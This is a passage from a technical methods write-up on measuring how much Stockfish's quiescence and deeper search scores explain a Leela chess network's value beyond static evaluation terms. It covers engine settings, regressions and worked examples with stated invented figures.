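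The simplest solution is to take positions from complete games and supply the real history, as Sandmann and colleagues did by downloading the game behind each puzzle. Jenner and colleagues instead fine-tuned a version of the network to use only the current board. Cruz also used this version and describes its performance as equivalent to the original's, but both studies concern the policy head, so anyone who wants to use its value should first check it against the original's. Another check, apparently not yet tried in published work, would be to calculate each value twice, once with the real history and once with the current board repeated in its place. Where the two values differ widely, the network may be relying on recent moves.

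The last choice is the exact set of weights. Leela's T82 network is a good candidate because its value head predicts game results and because Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in its policy. Published descriptions of its architecture conflict. Ruoss and colleagues call T82 a convolutional network with 768 filters and 15 blocks, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods of squares. Sandmann and colleagues describe a transformer with 15 layers and 24 attention heads, which pass information directly between distant squares.

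T82 is a transformer. Its full name on Leela Chess Zero's *Best Networks* page is T82-768x15x24h-swa-7464000, where "24h" means 24 attention heads, which ordinary convolutional networks don't have. The page lists the 768 and the 15 under "Filters" and "Blocks", terms left over from convolutional networks, but it uses the same headings for BT4, which is certainly a transformer. Ruoss and colleagues took T82 from this page and wrote that its precise architecture hadn't been reported, so the headings probably misled them. The project's history also supports T82 being a transformer. Leela Chess Zero's *2022 progress* (2023) describes the move towards transformers, and Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) names T78, not T82, as the strongest convolutional network.

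Whether T82 is convolutional affects how to interpret ChessBench. Ruoss and colleagues trained a small convolutional network that solved only 17.3% of puzzles, while T82 playing by value solved 95.9%. If T82 were convolutional, the gap would look like a huge effect of training method within one type of network. A comparison with an actual convolutional network from the Leela project would have to use Monroe and colleagues' Leela-CNN, which has 512 filters and 40 blocks and is a different network from T82.

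Even "T82" can mean either the original weights or the version without history. You can't tell which one a study used from its parameter count, because Jenner and colleagues report 109 million parameters and Sandmann and colleagues report about 95 million, though the latter say it is the same network. A comparison should therefore give the full file name and state whether the weights were fine-tuned.

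## Computing static, quiescence and deeper search scores for the same positions

The three Stockfish scores should differ only in how far the engine looks before it evaluates. This requires a version of Stockfish that still has the handcrafted evaluation. Some of its default settings also have to change, because they are meant for playing games, not for measurement.

### The recursions

Let e(P) be the handcrafted static evaluation of position P from the viewpoint of the player to move, so that a positive number favours whoever's turn it is. If that player isn't in check, the quiescence score is

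q(P) = max( e(P), max −q(P′) ),

where P′ runs over the positions that a capture leads to. Programmers call this way of writing minimax, with a minus sign for each change of turn, "negamax".

The player either makes the best capture or "stands pat", which means accepting the static score e(P) without capturing anything. Without this option, a player whose only capture was taking a defended pawn with the queen would have to make it. The Chessprogramming wiki justifies standing pat on the grounds that the player usually has a non-capturing move that at least matches the static score.

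A player in check can't rely on that. As the Chessprogramming wiki's *Quiescence Search* page explains, the check may be a threat that no move can answer. The player may therefore not stand pat, and the search tries every legal move:

q(P) = max −q(P′) over all legal moves.

The search to depth d is

N_d(P) = max −N_{d−1}(P′) over all legal moves, with N₀(P) = q(P).

Stalemate scores 0, and a checkmated player gets a very large negative score. As in Stockfish, the search scores the end of each line with q rather than e. S₀, S_q and S_D are e, q and N_D from White's viewpoint, so e, q and N_D are negated when Black is to move.

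### Two positions worked by hand

To keep the arithmetic simple, let e count only material, with a pawn worth 1, a knight 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Each position below comes with its FEN, the one-line text format that engines read.

**The queen recapture.** `6k1/5ppp/4p3/3Q4/3P4/8/5PPP/6K1 b - - 0 1`

White has a king on g1, a queen on d5 and pawns on d4, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8 and pawns on e6, f7, g7 and h7. White has just taken Black's queen on d5, say from b3, and it is Black's turn. The position is legal because nothing attacks White's king, and Black isn't in check because the pawn on e6 blocks the queen's diagonal to g8.

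White has 13 points and Black has 4, so S₀ = +9. From Black's viewpoint, e = −9. Black's only capture is pawn takes queen, which leaves each side with four pawns and White with nothing to capture. White stands pat at 0, so q = max(−9, 0) = 0.

**The knight fork.** `2r3k1/5ppp/8/3N4/8/7P/PP3PP1/6K1 w - - 0 1`

White has a king on g1, a knight on d5 and pawns on a2, b2, f2, g2 and h3. Black has a king on g8, a rook on c8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. It is White's turn and neither king is in check. Each side has 8 points of material, so S₀ = 0. White has no captures, so S_q = 0 as well.

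The knight can go to e7, where it checks the king and attacks the rook. No black piece can take the knight. The king can move only to f8 or h8, and after either move the knight takes the rook safely. White is then five points ahead.

| | Queen recapture | Knight fork |
|---|---|---|
| Static score S₀ | +9 | 0 |
| Quiescence score S_q | 0 | 0 |
| Search to depth 1 | 0 | +5 |
| Search to depth 2 | 0 | +5 |
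| Quiescence part of the correction, S_q − S₀ | −9 | 0 |
| Deeper part, S_D − S_q | 0 | +5 |

A depth-1 search finds the fork, even though winning the rook takes three plies. After the knight's check, the quiescence search has to try Black's king moves, and it then reaches the capture. If the quiescence search let Black stand pat while in check, the depth-1 score would be 0 and the fork would first appear at depth 2. A small difference in how the quiescence search treats checks can therefore change the depth at which a tactic first appears.

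### One evaluator at the end of every line

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the handcrafted evaluation gives a quiet position +0.2, Stockfish's NNUE network gives it +1.0, and searching changes neither score. Someone who takes S₀ from the handcrafted evaluation and S_D from a current Stockfish will report a search correction of 0.8, although search contributed nothing. With h for handcrafted and n for NNUE,

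S_D(n) − S₀(h) = [S_D(n) − S_D(h)] + [S_D(h) − S₀(h)].

Only the second bracket is the effect of search. The first contains whatever NNUE has learned about chess, tactics included.

A further problem is that a modern Stockfish might agree with a Leela network partly because the two learned from some of the same data. According to the Stockfish 16 release notes, training of the engine's network makes "ongoing utilization of Leela's data".

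Changing the evaluator changes which lines Stockfish searches as well as the scores at the end of them. In the 2022 source code, the engine decides which lines to abandon partly by comparing static scores with various margins.

### The last release with a handcrafted evaluation

Sources give different dates for the removal of Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation. The Chessprogramming wiki places the removal in Stockfish 16, released on 30 June 2023. Stockfish's documentation, as quoted in the Lichess post *SF wiki exploration*, gives August 2023.

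Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces the commit message for the removal, and the timestamp in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023) dates the change to 11 July 2023, eleven days after the release of Stockfish 16. The August date may refer to a later clean-up, because Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230809-1627* (2023) lists a change of 9 August that deleted leftover code for the old type of score. The Stockfish release notes for the next release, Stockfish 16.1 in February 2024, state that it "marks the removal of the traditional handcrafted evaluation". Stockfish 16 is therefore the last release with the handcrafted evaluation.

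| Release | Date | Default evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | November 2016 | Handcrafted |
| Stockfish 11 | January 2020 | Handcrafted |
| Stockfish 12 to 16 | September 2020 to June 2023 | NNUE, with the handcrafted evaluation in lopsided positions |
| Stockfish 16.1 onwards | From February 2024 | NNUE only |

Stockfish 12 to 16 are the easiest versions to misuse. The Chessprogramming wiki describes a change in August 2020 that made Stockfish a hybrid, using NNUE when material was fairly balanced and the handcrafted evaluation otherwise. By Stockfish 16, the handcrafted evaluation served only positions nearly decided by material, where its speed mattered more than its accuracy. In the queen-recapture position, a hybrid would probably use the handcrafted evaluation while White is a queen ahead and NNUE once Black has recaptured. The evaluator would then change partway through the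 exchange being measured. These releases therefore need the "Use NNUE" option turned off, though Stockfish 16.1 no longer has that option.

Stockfish 8 is the best choice for the main comparison because McGrath and colleagues used its evaluation terms. Stockfish 11, the last release before NNUE, is a stronger alternative and has no network setting to get wrong.

### Getting the static score

Stockfish's `eval` command evaluates a position "without performing any search", according to its documentation. The score it prints is from White's viewpoint, at least in the 2025 source code, while a search reports its score from the viewpoint of the player to move. Search scores therefore need their sign flipped in every position where Black is to move. The value of a Leela network also needs converting to White's viewpoint.

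Stockfish has no static score for positions in check. The 2025 code prints "none (in check)" instead of a number, and the 2022 search code leaves the static evaluation empty. It makes sense to exclude these positions from the comparison and report how many there were. This removes some tactical positions from the sample, so the comparison may slightly understate the role of tactics.

The evaluator used inside a search may also differ from the one `eval` uses. From depth 4 on, the 2022 code adjusts two quantities, "trend" and "optimism", according to the score from the previous round of searching. In the 2025 code, optimism feeds into the evaluation during a search, but `eval` sets it to zero. So the static score and the scores at the ends of the searched lines come from slightly different formulas. Anyone running the comparison should look for such adjustments in the source of the chosen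 release and switch them off before compiling.

A proposed check is to play out the line that Stockfish reports as best, run `eval` on the final position, and compare the result with the search score. If both scores come from the same evaluator, they should usually agree once they use the same sign convention.

Stockfish needs the whole FEN, including the count of moves since the last capture or pawn move. The 2025 code shrinks the evaluation as this count rises, by about 24% at 50. Stockfish also scores repeated positions as draws, so it should get the game's earlier moves whenever Leela does.

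### Running the quiescence search alone

No standard command returns the quiescence score. `go depth 1` tries every legal move before starting quiescence, which is enough to find the knight fork. `go depth 0` doesn't work either, because the 2022 code treats a depth of zero as no limit. The practical options are to add a command to Stockfish that calls its quiescence function, or to write the recursion for q in a separate program and use Stockfish only for e. The added command should pass the widest possible score bounds, because with narrow bounds the function may return only an upper or lower limit on the score.

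The two options don't give the same score. Stockfish's quiescence search considers captures, promotions to a queen and, on its first ply only, other moves that give check. It limits checks because, as UC Irvine's *ICS 180, Winter 1999* (1999) lecture notes point out, they can go on forever, while captures end when the pieces run out.

To save time, Stockfish also leaves out many of the moves that the formula for q includes. The 2022 code does this in three main ways:

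- It skips captures that a quick count of the exchange on that square shows to lose material.
- After the first two moves, it skips any other that doesn't give check, promote a pawn or recapture on the square where the opponent just moved.
- In check, once it has found a move that avoids a certain loss, it tries at most two quiet replies, although the textbook rule is to try them all.

Stockfish's quiescence search can find the knight fork because it considers quiet checks on the first ply, and the move to e7 is one. It would then score the position at about +5, where the captures-only formula gives 0. The search may still miss the fork, because it skips quiet moves with a poor record in the tables that the engine builds up as it searches.

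Stockfish's own quiescence function is the better choice for the main S_q because the deeper searches end in the same function, which gives S_D − S_q a clear meaning. In the 2022 code, starting the function at depth −1 instead of 0 leaves out quiet checks. Running it both ways would show how much of S_q comes from captures and how much from a single check. Newer versions no longer have this option; the code reprinted in *Quiescent Search* (2026) has no depth argument.

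### Why depth 12 doesn't mean twelve plies

In the formula for N_d, every line has the same length until the quiescence search begins. Stockfish's depth instead counts successive rounds of searching and has "no simple connection to the actual depth searched", according to Stockfish's *General terms* page. Three techniques account for most of the difference.

Pruning skips some moves entirely. In the 2022 code, with three plies of depth left, the engine may stop searching quiet moves after about six moves, or twelve if the player's static score has been improving.

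With reductions, the engine searches some moves less deeply than others. The formula in the 2022 code reduces the twentieth move at depth 12 by four or five plies, before further adjustments. If a move scores better than expected in the shallow search, the engine searches it again at full depth.

Extensions, by contrast, let the engine search a move one or two plies deeper than the nominal depth when that move looks clearly better than all the alternatives. In a depth-12 search, the 2022 code allows extensions until a line is 24 plies long.

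Stockfish's FAQ measures the combined effect by raising the number of positions searched to the power 1/depth. For Stockfish 15.1, the result falls to about 1.5 at high depths. At depth 50, that means roughly 640 million positions, which would be enough to try every move only about six plies ahead if each position had 30 legal moves. According to the FAQ, this is why Stockfish misses some short mates until high depths, although plain minimax would find them earlier.

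A tactic that first affects the score at depth 14 therefore needn't be 14 plies long. It may be a five-ply combination that begins with a quiet move the engine had been skipping, or a line longer than 14 plies that the engine reached by extending its search through forced replies. A separate program could compute N₁, N₂ and N₃ exactly for a few thousand positions by trying every move and applying Stockfish's evaluator at the end of each line. These values could then be compared with the scores Stockfish reports at depths 1 to 3.

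### Fixed depth or fixed nodes

A search can stop at a chosen depth or after visiting a chosen number of positions, called nodes. Neither limit gives every position the same amount of look-ahead.

Searching to a fixed depth may take many times as many nodes in a complicated middlegame as in a blocked endgame. With a fixed number of nodes, every position gets about the same amount of work, but the engine searches simple positions more deeply than tactical ones, where search matters most. A time limit has the same drawback, and its results also depend on the computer.

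Fixed depth suits the main comparison better than fixed node counts, since the comparison is about how scores change as search gets deeper. It also takes little compute, because Stockfish searches to depth 1, then 2, then 3, and prints a score each time, so a single run to depth 20 gives the whole series. The node count should be saved with each score. Repeating the analysis with fixed limits, such as 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 nodes, would show whether the pattern depends on measuring search by depth or by nodes.

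When a node limit interrupts a search, the last line printed may come from an unfinished round in which the engine had examined only some of the moves, so it is safer to take the score from the last completed depth. In longer searches, Stockfish also prints some provisional values labelled "lowerbound" or "upperbound". These are only bounds on the score, so they shouldn't be included in the regression.

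### Making each run independent

Stockfish stores search results in memory, in a hash table (also called a transposition table), and reuses them when it reaches the same position again. This helps in a game but distorts measurement, because a position's score can then depend on the order of analysis. For example, if the engine has just searched move 20 of a game to depth 20, a search of move 21 that is meant to be shallow can draw on those deeper results.

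The `ucinewgame` command prevents this. In the 2022 code, it clears the table and the records of which moves worked well in earlier searches. Those records affect which moves the engine prunes or searches less deeply. The command should run before every position, and the table size should stay the same throughout. The FAQ recommends 64 or 128 megabytes for analysis to depth 24 or a million nodes.

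The search should use one thread. Several threads share the table, and which of them writes to it first depends on timing, so the same search can return different scores on different runs. The 2022 code also changes the size of its reductions with the number of threads. With one thread, a cleared table and a limit on depth or nodes, a run should be repeatable. Stockfish's developers rely on this when they use the `bench` command, which searches a standard set of positions, and treat the total number of nodes as a signature for that version. Running `bench` before and after adding the quiescence command is an easy way to confirm that the addition hasn't altered the normal search.

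Endgame tablebases, which store the exact results of positions with few pieces, should be off. They replace the handcrafted evaluation with those results at the end of some lines, and since Stockfish 16 a tablebase win appears as a score of about 200 pawns. MultiPV, the number of best lines to report, should be 1. Stockfish doesn't check whether a FEN is legal and may crash on one that isn't, so a separate program has to check the positions first.

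### Units and mate scores

The static and searched scores also have to be in the same units. Through Stockfish 15, a score of +1 meant roughly the value of a pawn. Since 15.1, according to the release notes, the score has reflected the likelihood of winning, and +1 means a 50% chance of a win when Stockfish plays itself, according to the FAQ. If nearly all the other games are draws, the expected score is about 75%, whereas the Lichess formula gives 59% for +1. Stockfish 8 and 11 predate this change, but scores copied from a website or database may use the new scale.

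Stockfish reports a forced mate as, for example, "mate in 3" instead of in centipawns, and internally scores it as a very large constant minus the number of plies to mate. Using these internal scores in a regression would let a handful of mates outweigh thousands of ordinary positions. Once all the scores are on the network's scale, a forced mate can count as 1 for the winning side and −1 for the other, much as in Ruoss and colleagues' labels. A mate in two and a mate in nine then get the same score, which is appropriate here because Leela's value predicts who will win, not how soon.

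## Measuring how much of the static gap search accounts for

Once every position has a network value, a static score, a quiescence score and a series of deeper scores, regressions can show how much search adds to the static terms. Each regression predicts the network value for the same positions, and only the search score changes. No published study seems to report these figures for any network, so the worked example below uses invented numbers.

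### The regressions in order

Let x₀, x_q and x_d be the static, quiescence and depth-d scores after conversion from centipawns to the network's scale, where 1 is a certain win and −1 a certain loss. The first regression uses only static information:

v̂ = b + w₀x₀ + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …,

where the c's are the handcrafted terms. Its R-squared, R₀², gives the static gap, 1 − R₀². The second regression adds the quiescence correction:

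v̂ = b + w₀x₀ + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + u(x_q − x₀).

The remaining regressions use x_d − x₀ instead of the quiescence correction, with a separate fit for each depth, say 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. Every fit estimates all the weights again.

It is better to convert the scores to values before subtracting them. On the Lichess curve, a correction of −9 pawns lowers the value by about 0.93 if the static score was +9, but by only 0.07 if it was +18.

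The first regression should include the static score x₀ as well as the handcrafted terms, because a selection of terms doesn't add up to the whole score. For example, Stockfish 8 scores passed pawns separately, and the six terms in McGrath and colleagues' value regression leave them out. Without x₀, a search score would add information about passed pawns that the static score already contains, which would overstate the contribution of search. With x₀ included, adding the correction x_d − x₀ gives exactly the same fit as adding x_d.

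McGrath and colleagues minimized absolute errors because minimizing squared errors gave piece weights that were systematically too low. Unfinished exchanges may be part of the reason, since they have a lot of influence on a squared-error fit. The sequence here still needs least squares because R-squared is defined by squared errors, but its weights should not be read as piece values.

The evaluator's quality matters more for the search scores than for the handcrafted terms. Sandmann and colleagues argue that Stockfish 8's playing strength is irrelevant to their study because they use its terms to describe positions, not to judge who is winning. The same argument applies to the c's in the first regression, but not to x_d, because a search that ends in badly evaluated positions returns a bad score.

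### The share of the gap

The share of the static gap that a search score explains is

share = (R_d² − R₀²) / (1 − R₀²),

where R_d² is the R-squared with the depth-d correction included. A share of 0 means that search adds nothing to the static terms, and a share of 1 means that it accounts for everything they missed. Writing SSE for the sum of squared errors gives an equivalent form,

share = 1 − SSE_d / SSE₀,

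which doesn't contain the total variance of the value.

With one added score, the share equals a squared partial correlation, the correlation between two quantities after a regression has removed what other variables predict about both. To see why, take the residual of the value from the first regression, e_v. Then predict x_d from the same static terms and call that residual e_x. This is the part of the search score that static information can't supply. Adding x_d to the first regression amounts to predicting e_v from e_x. If r is the correlation between them, the prediction removes a fraction r² of the squared error that was left, so

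1 − R_d² = (1 − r²)(1 − R₀²),

and rearranging gives r² = (R_d² − R₀²) / (1 − R₀²), which is the share.

Wuensch (2013), in *Multiple R2 and Partial Correlation/Regression Coefficients*, does this calculation on student ratings of 50 university classes. Four predictors, including the quality of the exams and the expected grade, explain 57.22% of the variance in the overall rating. Adding the instructor's teaching skill raises this to 75.54%. The increase of 18.32 percentage points, divided by the 42.78% that was unexplained, gives about 0.428. Correlating the two sets of residuals and squaring the result also gives 0.428. It is correct to say either that teaching skill adds 18 percentage points or that it explains 43% of the remaining variance. A report on a chess network should give both figures, because if the static gap is tiny, search can explain a large share of it and still have only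 a small effect.

The two calculations agree exactly only on the positions used for the fit. On new positions they differ slightly, and a useless score can produce a negative share. The calculation to report is the ratio of R-squared values on new positions.

### A worked example

To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses one static score in place of all the static terms, and all its correlations are invented. The network's value correlates at 0.80 with the static score, 0.87 with the quiescence score and 0.92 with a deep search score. The static score correlates at 0.93 with the quiescence score and 0.82 with the deep search score.

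The static score alone explains 0.80² = 64% of the variance, which leaves a gap of 36%. With two predictors, the formula is

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²),

where r₁ and r₂ are the predictors' correlations with the value and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. For static and quiescence,

R² = (0.6400 + 0.7569 − 2 × 0.80 × 0.87 × 0.93) / (1 − 0.8649) = 0.1023 / 0.1351 ≈ 0.758.

For static and deep search,

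R² = (0.6400 + 0.8464 − 2 × 0.80 × 0.92 × 0.82) / (1 − 0.6724) = 0.2794 / 0.3276 ≈ 0.853.

| | Static alone | Static and quiescence | Static and deep search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 64.0% | 75.8% | 85.3% |
| Rise over static alone | – | 11.8 points | 21.3 points |
| Share of the gap | – | 33% | 59% |
| Partial correlation | – | 0.57 | 0.77 |

The partial correlations come from a separate formula, (r₂ − r₁r₁₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₁₂²)), and their squares are 0.33 and 0.59, as they should be.

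The quiescence and static scores correlate at 0.93, so the static score leaves only about 14% of the quiescence score's variance unexplained (1 − 0.93²). Yet that part accounts for a third of the gap. A few positions with pending captures could produce this pattern, since the two scores are identical in almost all other positions.

The 33% and 59% overlap, so they can't be added together. Separating them requires a regression that includes both corrections, which in turn requires the correlation between the quiescence and deep scores. If that correlation were 0.88 (also invented), the three scores together would explain 86% of the variance and 62% of the gap. Quiescence would then account for 33% of the gap if entered first, but only 3% if entered after deep search. The other 30% is information that both scores contain, which is attributed to simple captures when quiescence is entered first.

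### Replacing the static score is a different question

Adding the correction to the static terms tests whether search explains anything that they don't. Correlating the value with x₀, x_q and x_d separately looks simpler, but it only shows which of the three Stockfish scores the value most resembles.

In the worked example, including the static score happens to make little difference. The quiescence score explains 75.7% of the variance alone and 75.8% with the static score included. Deep search explains 84.6% alone and 85.3% with the static score included.

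The two estimates can also differ widely. Suppose (again with invented figures) that the static and deep scores each correlate 0.80 with the value and 0.80 with each other. Replacing the static score with the deep one leaves R-squared at 64%, which would suggest that search accounts for none of the gap. Using both scores raises R-squared to 71%, which closes about 20% of the gap.

The difference arises because x_d is x₀ plus the correction, so a regression on x_d alone has to give both parts the same weight. A network that has learned some tactics and missed others would fit better with a smaller weight on the correction than on the static score. Replacement also discards the separate weights of the handcrafted terms, so R-squared may fall merely because Stockfish and the network weight king safety differently. Adding the correction is therefore the right way to measure the share, though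 the replacement figures are worth printing beside it. If a search score fits much worse alone than with the static terms, the network and the engine probably differ on something that isn't tactical.

### Why each depth needs its own conversion

The conversion from centipawns to expected score depends on how reliable the centipawns are. Suppose 100 positions have a static score of +3, but in 20 of them Black is about to recapture the extra piece and level the game. If the network gives 0 to those 20 and 0.9 to the rest, its average value at +3 is 0.72. A deeper search scores those 20 at 0, which raises the network's average value at +3 to 0.9. The correct conversion curve is therefore steeper for the deeper score, even though the evaluator is the same.

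Using one curve for both static and deep scores would confuse the effect of search with the effect of a badly fitted scale. A curve that suits deep scores would make static predictions too extreme and exaggerate the share, while one that suits static scores would understate it. The regression weight can't correct this because it multiplies every value on the curve by the same factor, leaving their ratios unchanged. On the Lichess curve, one-pawn and three-pawn leads have values of 0.18 and 0.50, a ratio of 2.8. With a slope four times as steep, the values are 0.63 and 0.98, a ratio of 1.6.

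The shape of the curve can also change. The target is an expected score, in which a draw counts as half a win, as Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains, and v is twice that score minus 1. When strong engines play each other, a small advantage usually ends in a draw. The forum thread *New Stockfish 15,1 evaluations* gives these figures from Stockfish's own model, to which the Lichess formula makes a striking contrast:

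| Stockfish score | Expected score, Stockfish model | Expected score, Lichess formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| +0.50 | 52.7% | 54.6% |
| +1.00 | 74.9% | 59.1% |
| +1.50 | 97.3% | 63.5% |
| +2.00 | 99.9% | 67.6% |

The Stockfish column is nearly flat at first and then rises steeply, which no tanh curve can match. A curve with two fitted numbers does match it:

x = σ((S − a)/b) − σ((−S − a)/b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

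The first term is the chance of winning and the second is the chance of losing. The chance of winning is 50% when the score equals a, and b sets how gradually that chance changes around a. With a = 1 pawn and b = 0.175, the formula reproduces the win rates in the thread to within about 0.3 percentage points. With a = 0, it reduces to the tanh curve. A static score may well need a small a, because unfinished exchanges make the flat middle of the curve less distinct, while a deep score may need a larger one.

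Borrowing Stockfish's own numbers would be a mistake. According to Stockfish's FAQ, they describe games between two copies of the engine at 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. They also change between versions. The constant that converts internal units into a displayed +1 was 385 in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026) and 304 in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), so an internal score of 385 would display as about +1.27 under the later constant. It is safer to choose a and b separately at each depth so that x is as close as possible to the network's value.

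According to the commit message in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533* (2020), the conversion also has to reflect the stage of the game to fit well, because +1 is more likely to win in the early middlegame than in a late endgame. The 2026 version of the model uses the material on the board to account for this. The comparison could do the same by letting a and b depend on material, with the same form of dependence at every depth.

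Refitting the curve doesn't alter what search found. According to course notes from the University at Buffalo, a chess program can transform its evaluations in any way that keeps moves in the same order. A plain minimax search selects the same position before and after such a transformation, so converting the final score gives the same result as converting every evaluation in the tree.

### Forced mates and decided games

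Forced mates can still dominate the fit when centipawn scores are capped. Maesumi's cap of 5,000 centipawns is 50 times a one-pawn lead, so one capped mate would contribute as much to the variance as 2,500 positions in which one side is a pawn ahead. Converting the scores to the network's scale removes most of the problem.

Mate scores cause a smaller distortion. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) notes that Leela assigns 1 or −1 only when it finds a forced mate and that Stockfish scores positions differently, which artificially inflates the differences between Stockfish's evaluations relative to Leela's. That study used Leela with its search. In a single pass without search, the network may give 0.93 to a position in which Stockfish finds mate in nine. Labeling every mate as 1 would cause a slightly larger error at each depth, because deeper searches find more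 mates. One remedy is to replace the 1 at each depth with the network's average value for the positions where Stockfish finds mate, taken from the winning side's viewpoint. Mates that the network misses entirely should stay in the sample, because they are real disagreements.

Decided games affect the static gap far more than the share. Take 500 undecided positions in which the value has a variance of 0.2, and suppose that the mean squared error is 0.1 with static terms and 0.04 with deep search. R-squared is 50% for static terms and 80% with search, so the share is 60%. Now add 500 positions that one side has already won, half of them for White, with values of 1 and −1 that both regressions predict perfectly. The static R-squared jumps to 92% and the gap falls from 50% to 8%. The share is still 60%, because the new positions add nothing to either sum of squared errors. (All these figures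 are invented.)

This works only if the curve fits the decided positions. If it levels off at 0.9 instead of 1, thousands of trivial wins each contribute a small error, and a change in the curve from one depth to the next can look like an effect of search. Repeating the analysis on only the positions where |v| is below, for example, 0.9 would show whether this has happened. The cut-off should use the network's value or the static score, because a cut-off based on the search score would change the sample with depth.

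### When a linear formula makes the gap too large

A weighted sum of raw static terms can miss knowledge that is entirely static, which adds to the measured gap. In the simplest case, a linear function that gives 0.2 for a one-pawn lead gives 1.8 for a one-queen lead, although the value can't exceed 1. McGrath and colleagues avoided this by using a tanh function.

Combinations of terms are harder to handle. *Giraffe* describes how Stockfish's material term gave a bonus for having both bishops and used polynomial regression for more complex interactions between pieces. A regression on plain piece counts would leave all of this in the residual, even though Stockfish calculates it without any search. The same is true of the rule that an exposed king matters more while the queens are on the board.

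Search may then get credit for static knowledge. If an exposed king tends to lose material within ten plies when queens are present, x_d will reflect the rule that the static formula left out. Suppose a better static formula raised R₀² in the worked example from 64% to 70%, and the regression with deep search stayed at 85.3%. The gap would shrink from 36% to 30%, and the share of it attributed to search would fall from 59% to 51%.

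The first regression should therefore include products of terms, such as king safety multiplied by the number of queens. It remains linear in its weights, so the formula for the share still holds. A more thorough check is to train a flexible model, such as a set of decision trees, on only the same handcrafted terms and add its prediction as another static predictor. A model given the whole board could learn tactics and become a small value network.

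### The same positions at every depth

All the regressions should use the same positions. If a depth-20 search crashes or times out on a position, that position has to come out of the depth-1 analysis too. Otherwise the deep regressions would use an easier sample, since the positions that take longest to search are often the most tactical.

The list also needs to be split into positions for fitting and held-out positions for measuring R-squared. Adding a predictor can never lower R-squared on the positions used for fitting, so even a random number would appear to explain a little of the gap there. The conversion curves and the flexible static model, like the weights, need to be fitted without the held-out positions.

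Positions should be split into fitting and test sets by game, because positions a few moves apart are nearly the same. McGrath and colleagues limited AlphaZero's training to an average of at most 30 positions per game for this reason, but they sampled positions for their regressions without regard to game. With 100,000 fitting positions drawn from about 100,000 games, a test position would more often than not come from the same game as at least one fitting position. This overlap could matter for a set of decision trees, though it can hardly matter for a formula with six weights.

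Separate games can still contain identical positions. Ruoss and colleagues took their test games from a different month, but 14.7% of the test boards were still in the training data, mostly from openings. They kept these boards to avoid changing the distribution. Removing them would be simpler for the comparison, because opening positions are mostly quiet and provide little information about tactics.

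Treating positions from the same game as independent also makes confidence intervals too narrow. With m positions per game and a correlation of ρ between their squared errors, the effective sample is smaller by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 30 positions from each of 1,000 games and a hypothetical correlation of 0.3, the factor is 9.7, so the 30,000 positions give as much information as about 3,100 independent ones. Taking one position from each of 30,000 games avoids this loss and takes no extra engine time.

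If there are several positions per game, a bootstrap by game gives valid confidence intervals. Each repetition draws held-out games at random, with replacement, until it has as many games as the original sample, and takes all the positions from each game drawn. It then calculates R₀², R_q², every R_d² and the shares on that same sample. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results for each share is its 95% confidence interval.

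Because every depth is calculated on the same bootstrap resamples, the bootstrap can measure the difference between two depths directly, by subtracting one share from the other in each resample. This paired comparison can be more precise than comparing the two shares' separate intervals, because a resample with many hanging queens raises both shares together. Suppose the share is 55% at depth 8 and 59% at depth 12, each give or take 4 points (invented figures). The difference could be 4 points, give or take 1, in which case the improvement is real even though the two intervals overlap.

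## Why a shrinking residual does not by itself show look-ahead

Even if the regressions show the residual shrinking steadily as Stockfish searches deeper, by more than chance could explain, the network may not be looking ahead. There are at least four possible explanations for a shrinking residual, and only one of them involves look-ahead.

### Four explanations

The network may look ahead. In the knight-fork position, its layers might represent the check on e7, the king's reply and the capture of the rook. Its value would then be high for the same reason as Stockfish's searched score, and the value and score would agree once Stockfish searched far enough to find the fork.

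The network may instead have learned patterns that predict how tactics turn out, without representing any moves. Stockfish's NNUE is probably an example. According to *Chess AI* (2021), NNUE's training labels came from searches of "moderate" depth, but it has only four layers, which leave little room to work through a line of play. If NNUE's static score replaced Leela's value in the regressions, deeper search scores would probably shrink that residual too.

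Search also uncovers positional weaknesses. In the game where Leela trapped Stockfish's rook with a pawn move, the network of Monroe and Chalmers favours Leela's side as soon as the trap is possible. Stockfish's score turned against it only several moves later, even though it was searching hundreds of millions of positions. A trapped rook is a lasting weakness, and a network could learn to penalise it without calculating any moves. A deep enough search finds the material that the weakness eventually loses, which brings its score into agreement with the network's. Because this agreement appears only when the search gets deeper, it looks like evidence that the network sees tactics.

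A better evaluator can sometimes take the place of that extra depth. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) tests later versions of Stockfish on two positions that Stockfish 8 misjudged in its match against AlphaZero. Stockfish 12 and 14, which both use NNUE, scored one of the positions as equal. These versions also search better than Stockfish 8, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the evaluator.

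The last explanation is statistical. The network's value and the search score are both estimates of how good the position really is. As the search gets more accurate, its score will agree better with any other reasonable estimate, however that estimate was made.

### Two estimates of one truth

Let T be the true value of a position, and suppose that the network's value and the depth-d search score each equal T plus an error:

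v = T + a,

x_d = T + b_d.

Suppose also that T, a and b_d are independent of one another. Write A for the variance of the network's error and B_d for the variance of the search error, and choose the scale so that T has a variance of 1. The covariance of v and x_d is then 1, because T is the only thing they have in common. Their variances are 1 + A and 1 + B_d, so their squared correlation is

r² = 1 / ((1 + A)(1 + B_d)).

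The share of the value's variance that the search score leaves unexplained is 1 − r². With a network error of 0.2 and search errors that fall from 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.1 (all invented), the results are:

| Search error B_d | Squared correlation | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 48% |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 24% |
| 0 (perfect search) | 0.83 | 17% |

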